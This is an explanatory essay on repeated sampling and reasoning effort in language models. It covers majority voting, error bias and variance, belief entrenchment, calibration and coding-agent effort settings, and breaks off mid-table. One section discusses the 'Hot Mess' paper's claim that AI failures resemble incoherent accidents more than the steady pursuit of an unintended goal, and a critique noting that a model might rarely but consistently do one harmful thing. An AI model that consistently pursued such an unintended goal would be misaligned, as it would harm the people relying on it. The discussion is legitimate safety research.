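A model can answer a question several times separately and give its most common answer, instead of writing one longer trace. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. Until then, a model usually wrote one chain of reasoning, taking the most probable token at each step. Wang and colleagues had it pick tokens partly at random, so that it wrote a different chain each time, and then counted only the final answers. With 40 chains per question, Google's PaLM-540B got 74.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems right, up from 56.5% with a single chain.

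"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" hypothesizes that correct chains tend to agree more than incorrect ones do. That's plausible for arithmetic, where there are many ways to go wrong and most lead to different numbers, but less plausible when a question has one tempting wrong answer.

### How a vote changes accuracy

With two options, all the wrong answers are the same, so they can't split the vote. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the majority of an odd number $n$ of samples is right is

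$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For five samples, this adds up the chances of getting exactly three, four and five right. If $p$ is 0.6, these chances are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68.3% of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, it's right 31.7% of the time.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) assumes that samples are independent once we fix the question. The model's mistakes are still related if we don't know how hard the question is, because one wrong answer suggests that $p$ is low, which makes another wrong answer more likely.

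With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer the model gives 20% of the time can win if all its other answers differ from one another. For a given $p$, majority voting therefore does worst with two options.

### Easy and hard questions together

In a real set of questions, $p$ varies from question to question. Suppose a model's samples are right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. The table shows how voting affects accuracy on each half, again with two options per question.

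| Samples per question | Accuracy on the easier half | Accuracy on the harder half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% |
| Limit with very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easier half and lowers it by 4.8 on the harder half. After that, the easier half has little left to gain while the harder half keeps getting worse. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that this rise and fall happens whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 100% and the share of hard questions is large enough. Liu shows that as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which a single sample is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the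 time.

So voting removes random error but makes systematic error consistent. A very large vote identifies the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not that answer is correct.

A developer can start testing whether voting will help by taking two samples per question on a set with an answer key. In the mixed example, one sample would be right and the other wrong on about 37% of questions, and both would be wrong on about 19%. If those shares are exact, Liu's bounds put the accuracy of a three-sample vote between 62.1% and 70.1%, but the accuracy of a very large vote could be anywhere from 26% to 99%. Two samples per question might therefore justify a small vote, but they give almost no information about a large one.

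### What agreement is evidence of

Samples can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the model answers a question from the mixed set five times. If all five answers match, it should be about 85% confident in that answer. If they split three to two, it should be about 50% confident, so knowing which answer has the majority doesn't help.

If samples on the harder half were right only 5% of the time instead of 40%, five identical answers would be right only 36% of the time, and the model should choose the option that none of the samples gave. How much the model should trust agreement therefore depends on how often it is consistently wrong, and taking more samples won't measure that.

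Consistent errors seem to be common. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether coding agents' work met each item on a list of requirements. On about a fifth of the items, it was wrong more often than right. Single judgements on those items were right 10.5% of the time, and majority votes of five were right 4.4% of the time. The paper also reports 0.0% for majorities of nine, but this was inevitable because the items were selected for having a wrong majority among the same nine judgements. The 10.5% is better evidence, because it would be nearer to 50% if most of these items were close calls.

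Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small models without reasoning training on all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, the vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the gains were rarer but larger. A model that doesn't know which kind of question it is facing should go by the average, so this isn't a reason to stop voting. (Llama-3-8B was also barely better than chance to begin with, since each question has four options.)

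In Bahuguna's tests, when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepts the most common answer among eight samples if at least six give it, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples but didn't improve accuracy.

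Stronger models make consistent errors too. Bahuguna describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of financial questions. The models got about 90% right, but 60% of their errors were on questions they answered in largely the same way regardless of wording. The study measured agreement across wordings, which isn't quite the same as agreement across samples. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested repeated samples of Google's Gemini on questions about videos. A vote among three runs scored 77.4, against 78.5 for a single call, because the model tended to misread a scene in the same way each time. These errors resemble those that distractors caused in the counting tasks.

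Some bad votes come from scattered answers rather than a consistent error. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes among five samples from two small models. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had only one or two votes, and the right answer was often among the losers. A model can see when a vote is this close, and should then have little confidence in the result.

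*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* argues for giving more weight to confident samples. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared plain voting with weighted alternatives in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none of the alternatives reliably beat plain voting.

A model can also take a majority vote and then reason further about whether to overrule it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts how often overruling the vote corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The method of counting is the same as in Yang and colleagues' formula, with the vote as the initial answer.

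### Splitting error into bias and variance

Random and systematic error have an exact definition. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose the model is right on a question with probability $q$. The expected squared error of a single answer is $1-q$, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-q}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

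The bias term is the error that would remain if we averaged a very large number of answers. The variance measures how widely single answers scatter around that average.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to ask how reasoning models fail. They define error-incoherence over a set of questions as

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

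It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter. It is also the chance that a second attempt would be right, given that the first was wrong, which is 49% in the mixed example. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a different version, based on logarithms of probabilities.

The split also shows why averaging is safer than voting. Suppose $q$ is 0.4 and the model takes a very large number of samples. If it uses each answer's share of the samples as its credence, its squared error is 0.36. If it reports the winning answer, which is wrong in this case, as certain, its squared error is 1. That is worse than the 0.6 it could expect from reporting a single sample as certain. Over the whole mixed set, the expected squared error is 0.375 for a single sample, 0.5 for the winner of a very large vote, and 0.19 for the shares.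 A model that has to act may still pick the winner, but it shouldn't treat that answer as certain.

### When longer reasoning scatters

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared attempts at the *same* question. On GPQA, they split each question's samples at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. They found the same on coding tasks when they split attempts by the number of actions.

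Requesting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may give a model more chance to go back and correct its mistakes. So allowing more reasoning doesn't seem to cause incoherence, even though an attempt that happens to run long is a sign of it. An attempt that runs unusually long for its question is a reason to try the question again and compare the answers.

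They also tested averaging directly, using 320 o4-mini samples for each GPQA question. Averaging the probabilities from $E$ samples cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts.

Althoubi's main result seems to conflict with the finding about long attempts. Althoubi kept the model's weights fixed, switched only its reasoning mode, and found in all ten comparisons that reasoning made two independent wrong answers *more* likely to match. But turning reasoning on is more like raising the budget than like having an attempt run long, and larger budgets also made errors slightly more consistent in Hägele and colleagues' study. Reasoning may remove careless mistakes first and leave the errors a model makes reliably, which would give voting less to fix. In Althoubi's data, a vote could change the result on 2.7 times fewer problems when reasoning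 was on.

### Is incoherence good news about misalignment?

Hägele and colleagues argue that if long tasks produce mostly incoherent errors, future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They still worry about goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which would show up as bias.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". It is a proportion, so a model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the results on model size are mixed at best. (In the Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became more coherent with size, and errors on the hardest ones somewhat less so.)

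In the comments on that post, the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They revised their blog post but defended the paper. One of them replied that if a powerful model's deviations from its training goal were mostly variance, the model would at least not pursue the same wrong goal from one run to the next.

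That is true of the deviations the variance describes, but the measure pools all errors together. If a model made thousands of scattered mistakes and also, on rare occasions, consistently did one harmful thing, its incoherence would still be close to 1. Errors on science questions mostly reflect what a model can't do, and I expect we can learn little from them about what it would do on those occasions. The experiments therefore support only the narrower reading, about whether errors repeat.

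*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any of them. The longer attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, not the model. A model deciding whether to sample again can still use the pattern, whatever its cause. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single number can't distinguish a model that loses track of its instructions from one that never looks for information it needs.

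### Answering the same question over and over

Each sample in a vote is generated without the others in its context. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instead had a model answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, so that each answer followed all the earlier ones. They recorded the probability the model gave each option at every step. If those probabilities were a martingale, each option's average probability over many runs would stay at its starting value.

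When Llama-3.1-8B answered a commonsense question repeatedly, the average moved substantially over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier answers summarize how unsure it is. It repeats them if they are nearly all the same and keeps varying its answers if they differ.

The settled answers were much worse than the ones the model gave when asked normally. The table shows Llama's accuracy on three sets of questions. For the middle column, Kim and colleagues began the sequence with five answers, each obtained by asking the question separately.

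| Questions | Repeated answers | Repeated answers after five separate ones | Asked once, normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 50.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 62.6% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 46.0% | 61.2% | 61.2% |

Starting from separate answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to barely above the normal level. The low figures in the first column may come partly from the unusual instruction, which asks for a string of letters and shows an example of one. Whatever the cause, if a model had predicted where its repeated answers to the commonsense questions would settle and given those answers immediately, its accuracy would have fallen from 78% to 50%.

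Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. The drift mostly disappeared and accuracy stayed about the same, but they say the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. A model's beliefs can settle because it has finished working something out, or because it has read its own answer five times and taken the repetition as support, even though those earlier answers add no new evidence. Belief entrenchment, where a model keeps moving in the direction it already leaned, may have a similar cause.

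## Forecasts: predictable shifts of opinion during reasoning

Nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check on a model's reasoning that needs only the model's own opinions. If those opinions have the martingale property, the model's credence before reasoning shouldn't predict whether reasoning will raise or lower it. The paper tests whether it does, to detect belief entrenchment, a tendency to move further in the direction one already leaned, whatever the evidence.

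### Calculating the score

For each question, write $b$ for the credence before some reasoning and $\Delta b$ for the change that the reasoning makes. The Martingale Score, $M$, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts $\Delta b$ from $b$:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\,b + \varepsilon, \qquad M = \frac{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)(\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is whatever the line fails to predict, and the bars mark averages. Suppose a model forecasts four events.

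| Event | Credence before reasoning | Credence after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |

The average starting credence is 0.5 and the average change is 0. The top of the fraction is therefore $(-0.3)(-0.06) + (-0.1)(-0.01) + (0.1)(0.03) + (0.3)(0.04) = 0.034$, the bottom is 0.2, and $M$ is 0.17. If one forecast starts ten points higher than another, we expect its change to be 1.7 points higher. A negative $M$ would mean that high credences tend to fall and low ones to rise.

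The slope doesn't capture every predictable change. If reasoning raised all four credences by 0.1, the next change would be predictable, but $M$ would be 0. A positive slope also doesn't always mean entrenchment. If the four changes were +0.02, +0.04, +0.06 and +0.08, $M$ would be 0.1, even though A and B had moved against the model's initial leaning. To be sure of entrenchment, we'd also want to know that the line crosses zero near 0.5.

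### Positive slopes in most settings

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The questions about values came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. For the paper reviews, the model played a conference official deciding whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews.

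The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, a system prompt to think critically, or one to argue only for what they already believed. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated the belief after each step.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 settings with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step averages for forecasting and ChangeMyView are taken directly from the paper, and the other averages are calculated from its published scores.

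| Questions | Average slope, step by step | Positive slopes | Average slope, debate | Positive slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper reviews | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

For paper reviews with step-by-step reasoning, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086. That figure matches their individual scores only if we ignore the minus signs.

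These slopes are for a single step, about a paragraph of reasoning, so even small ones can add up. If the same slope applied at each of ten steps, with no drift at 0.5, a credence of 0.6 would drift to about 0.64 on a forecasting question and 0.77 on a ChangeMyView post.

Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained to reason at length, had clearly less entrenchment than the others. He et al. didn't study such models systematically, so we shouldn't assume the results carry over to the reasoning models of late 2026. They conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. That fits the forecasting results, where none of the debate slopes differed significantly from zero, but in paper reviews the average slope was higher with debate than without it.

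The three negative slopes are odd because they all came from paper reviews in which the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief, which should be especially likely to produce entrenchment. Perhaps the models argued for the same verdict on nearly every paper. High and low ratings would then have moved towards each other, making the slope negative even though the reasoning was completely one-sided.

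### What a predictable shift proves

A predictable shift shows that something is wrong with a model's opinions, but the error may be in the quick answer. Suppose that whenever a model first gives an event a probability of 0.6, reasoning raises it to 0.75. This is an improvement or not depending on how often such events happen. If they happen with frequency $p$ and the model states a probability of $x$, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$.

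| How often events given 0.6 happen | Expected Brier score at 0.6 | Expected Brier score at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| 67.5% | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.263 |

Reasoning corrected an underconfident quick answer in the top row, but in the bottom row it worsened a quick answer that was exactly right. The Martingale Score is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how the forecast events turned out.

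Suppose the model learns about this drift and has to answer now. In the top row, it should say 0.75. In the bottom row, it should stay at 0.6, and if it does reason for longer, it should correct the result back down. It can't tell which row it is in from its changes of mind alone, so it needs outcomes to determine whether to trust its immediate answer or its longer reasoning.

If we know the outcomes, we can make the comparison exact. We subtract each quick credence from the outcome (1 or 0) and regress the difference on the quick credence. The slope, $K$, is zero if the quick answers are calibrated, meaning that events given 60% happen 60% of the time, and so on. It is positive if they are underconfident. The error left after reasoning is the original error minus the change, so its slope is $K - M$. The drift is therefore the right size when $M$ equals $K$, and it should be zero only if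 the quick answers were already calibrated.

The innocent explanation of a positive $M$ therefore only works if quick answers are underconfident. That would be a little surprising, because models are usually overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. If quick forecasts are overconfident too, $K$ is negative and any positive drift makes them worse.

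### The link to accuracy

He et al. had outcomes for the forecasting questions and compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score across their settings. Settings with larger Martingale Scores had worse forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a setting with a Martingale Score near 0 had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and one with a Martingale Score of 0.04 had a Brier score above 0.25. The relationship held when they controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of reasoning.

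This is some evidence that the drift He and colleagues found is the harmful kind. But it compares settings, not a model's answers before and after reasoning. A model that is bad at forecasting might also drift more, without the drift causing its errors. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so a model that keeps reversing itself can score the same as one that grows more confident in its initial view.

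A Brier score of 0.25 is also a weak baseline, since always saying 50% achieves it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search, uses the base rate as its reference. If 30% of the events in a set happen, always saying 30% gives a Brier score of 0.21. A model that scores 0.24 on that set does better than always saying 50% but worse than always saying 30%.

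He and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. But they propose the Martingale Score largely for questions that have no answer key, and the paper reviews were the closest they came to testing it on questions of judgement. The ChangeMyView posts, which had the highest average slope for step-by-step reasoning, have no outcomes to test it against.

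They found that, on average, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth, and that R1's changes were more likely to do so than other models'. But they measured closeness as the plain distance between the credence and the outcome, which can shrink when a model merely becomes more extreme. In the bottom row of the table above, the expected distance falls from 0.48 to 0.45 while the Brier score gets worse. We'd need the Brier scores before and after reasoning to know whether the models improved.

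### Whose beliefs, and how noisy?

The beliefs in this experiment are ratings from a judge, GPT-4o, which He and colleagues asked for its own probability, as an independent observer, before the model's reasoning began and after each step. The Martingale Score therefore partly measures how GPT-4o's ratings change as it reads an argument. A one-sided argument could shift those ratings even if the confidence of the model that wrote it never changed.

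The judge's ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems. These are good correlations for the level of belief. But the slopes depend on changes of a few hundredths from one step to the next, and two judges could agree well about levels while disagreeing about most of the changes.

Random error in the ratings has a more predictable effect. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that it pushes the slope *down*. If the judge happens to rate the first belief too high, the change from it will look too low, so high starting beliefs will seem to fall. Let $V$ be the variance of the true beliefs and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the error. A perfectly rational reasoner will then appear to have a slope of

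$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the ratings are typically off by 0.05. A true slope of zero would then be measured as about −0.038, and a measured slope of +0.037 would mean a true slope of about +0.078. So if the judge's errors are independent from step to step, they can't have produced the positive slopes, and the real entrenchment is stronger than the measured slopes indicate.

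The errors in the judge's ratings may not be independent. The judge received the whole sequence of steps at once and rated them all in one reply. He and colleagues told it to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but it had already read the end of the argument. If that influenced its early ratings, the errors would be correlated and could push the slope in either direction.

Akke and colleagues' correction uses the rating from one step further back. They divide the covariance between the latest change and that older rating by the covariance between the two successive ratings. The older rating has its own error, which doesn't appear in the latest change, so the bias disappears as long as the errors are independent. On a simulated rational reasoner, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. (The researchers credit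 Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias, during a search for bugs.)

Another way to avoid the problem is to read the probabilities directly from the model instead of using a judge. Kim and colleagues did this, so a judge's errors can't explain the drift they found, but their model was repeating answers instead of reasoning towards one.

### New evidence reverses the pattern

Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment when models received new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments in chemistry and biology over ten rounds, seeing the results after each one. The researchers estimated how strongly each model believed that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. Even after the correction for noise, the slopes were negative in every round. The models over-reacted to the latest results and gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs.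 Their first change of mind was about three times as large as the later ones.

A second measure, which inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose, gave similar results, so the over-reaction wasn't limited to excited language in the reasoning.

Language models therefore don't always become entrenched as they reason. In the study by He and colleagues, models received nothing new after the question and mostly moved further the way they already leaned. In the study by Akke and colleagues, models read new results and moved too far in response. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the new evidence. Still, any correction for a model's drift should at least take into account whether the model will receive new evidence or only reason for longer, because the correction might have opposite signs in the two cases.

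### Does more effort improve calibration?

Several studies measure accuracy by comparing answers at different levels of effort with a known result, instead of inferring it from drift. Their results vary a good deal.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. The scientists who wrote the reports had labelled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the model had to guess the label. Accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking and rose to 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens. It then dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens and slowly recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

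The rise is only ten statements out of 300 and could easily be chance. The drop below the starting level is 18 statements, which is more convincing, though it's strange that the model did worst with a moderate budget. Gemini also overestimated the scientists' confidence more as it reasoned, from 6% with no thinking to 21% at 384 tokens. On a similar task about which substances cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was switched on.

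The task is fairly different from forecasting, because the right answer is the confidence that a group of scientists reported, not whether the statement is true. A model could be well calibrated about the climate and still do badly at guessing which statements a committee rated "medium" and which it rated "high".

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each of 400 questions, the model gave an estimate and a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Across all the reasoning models, higher effort widened the ranges but had no clear effect on the accuracy of the estimates or on how often the ranges contained the true value.

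The average conceals differences between models. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. The error of DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 6% to 24%, but at low effort the model ran out of tokens on most questions and answered only 11% of them. Those questions were probably easy, so the increase is misleading in the same way as the falling accuracy among unfinished chains on MATH-500.

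*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most direct test on forecasts. It has 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. Models gave ranges they were 90% sure of. In the comparison of effort levels, they had some background text but couldn't search.

The table shows the percentage of ranges that contained the true value. The figures in brackets are scores that penalise both misses and unnecessarily wide ranges, so lower is better.

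| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 (7.45) | 69.7 (7.05) | 72.6 (6.74) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 (8.35) | 71.4 (8.12) | 72.7 (7.80) |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 (7.43) | 78.4 (6.97) | 76.0 (7.42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 (8.62) | not available | 65.0 (8.29) |

A model can always include more true values by giving wider ranges, so the figures in brackets matter most. Opus 4.5 improved on both measures at each effort level, and this is the best evidence in the group that longer reasoning can improve forecasts without new information. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. All four models were still overconfident at every level, because their 90% ranges included the true value less than 90% of the time.

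Effort helped Opus 4.5 here but did not improve its estimates of population statistics, perhaps because the background text gave it information to reason from. A model can work out a sensible range from a description of the silver market. If it doesn't know how conscientious Germans are, it has much less to reason from.

Mei and colleagues compared three levels of reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and measured the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy. On the science questions in GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and shrank the gap by 5.5% compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and the gap grew by much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

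Reasoning tends to raise confidence, but calibration improves only if accuracy rises too, so an increase in confidence is poor evidence that the reasoning went well. A model that has reasoned for a long time about something it doesn't know should probably report less confidence than it ended up with. Mei and colleagues tried something similar by giving the finished reasoning to a fresh session and asking it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

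### Reasoning with a search engine

A forecaster who searches gets evidence as well as time to think, and evidence alone can improve a forecast. In the 2025 study *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, models' Brier scores generally improved as the event drew nearer because more information was available. In the last few hours, market prices improved faster than the models' forecasts, apparently because traders took in breaking news more quickly.

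In Lacombe and colleagues' study, search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%, while the best thinking budget reached only 45.0%. They conclude that models lack evidence more than reasoning ability. But the climate reports are public and print each confidence label right after its statement, so the model may often have looked up the answer, which it couldn't do when forecasting an event that hasn't happened yet.

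Searching the web can also make estimates worse. Hobor and colleagues let some models search on a smaller set of questions, at low effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%, while GPT-5.2, which had been the least accurate, seemed to improve. The researchers had calculated the true values from raw data, and these values didn't appear in published sources, so a search would tend to find figures for a slightly different group or question. A model that already had a good estimate could easily replace it with one of these figures.

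In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 use low, medium and high effort to forecast 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. An ordinary agent, which searched, thought about what it found and then named a probability, did much worse at low effort than at the higher levels. The number of searches also changed with the effort setting, so we can't tell whether the agent gained from thinking more or from reading more, though this may not matter to someone choosing a setting.

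The paper's own method depended much less on effort. The agent starts from a calculated probability, such as one from a standard model of weekly share-price movements, then adjusts the odds for each further piece of evidence. Suppose the starting probability is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, and a news report is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 3, and the probability rises to 0.57. With this method, GPT-5.4 beat the market's prices at all three effort levels. Higher effort may therefore help an ordinary agent partly by making up for the lack of a procedure.

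More searching didn't reliably help either. Cao and colleagues compared two kinds of agents on 37 events. Some chose a calculation first and then looked up the numbers for it, while others began by searching freely. The free searchers made twice as many searches, but their starting probabilities had a slightly worse Brier score, 0.088 against 0.080.

Cao and colleagues also had a model check GPT-5.4's adjustments on questions about share prices after the outcomes were known. GPT-5.4 overstated the importance of evidence much more often than it understated it, the same mistake Akke and colleagues found in models choosing experiments. This suggests that a model that has just found a striking news story should move its forecast less than it is inclined to.

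## Coding agents: choosing an effort level before starting

A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. A user who gives it a bug to fix has to choose an effort setting before the agent has looked at anything. The agent could choose the setting itself, but it would also have to predict how much extra reasoning will help on a task it hasn't started.

### The value of computation

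In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action with costs and benefits like any other. On their account, the value of a computation is the improvement you expect it to make to your eventual decision, minus its cost. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes this for one more step of reasoning as

$$E[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] - \kappa,$$

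where $s_t$ is the reasoner's state after $t$ steps, $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping there and acting on the best answer so far, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the step. The reasoner should take the step if the total is positive.

Further thought has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in a claim, must say whether it is true, and expects further thought to move its credence to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. If it answers now, it will be right 60% of the time. If it thinks first, it will say "true" at 0.9 and "false" at 0.3, and be right 80% of the time. But if further thought could only move its credence to 0.65 or 0.55, it would say "true" either way and still be right 60% of the time.

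Looking one step ahead isn't always enough, though. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the best policy computes whenever a one-step forecast favours computing, but a one-step forecast tends to stop too early. For example, suppose a model answers a two-option question by majority vote, and each sample is right 60% of the time. A second sample alone doesn't improve its accuracy, because there is no reason to prefer either answer if the two disagree. A model looking one step ahead would therefore stop after one sample, even if more samples took almost no compute, although two more would raise its accuracy to 64.8%.

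They also prove that the best policy never expects to spend more on computing than perfect information would be worth. If a right answer is worth \$10 and the quick answer is right 90% of the time, that limit is \$1. (The policy can still end up spending more on a particular occasion.)

For a choice between two effort settings, let $g$ be the probability that low effort would fail and high effort would succeed, and $\ell$ the probability of the reverse. If a success is worth $v$, high effort is the better choice when

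$$v\,(g - \ell) > c_{high} - c_{low}.$$

This is the same accounting that Yang and colleagues use, with a price added. But nobody observes $g$ or $\ell$ on a single task. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value the buyer can't judge even after buying it. Car repair is a standard example, because you can see that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

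### What higher effort bought

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of effort on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and two kinds of agent task. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks at a Linux command line. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent tries to fix real issues in software projects and succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. The study used 44 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Because agents are expensive to run, each model attempted each agent task once per effort setting, compared with ten attempts per AIME problem and four per GPQA question.

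The table shows success rates for four of the eight models at low effort and at the highest effort tested. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
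| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |

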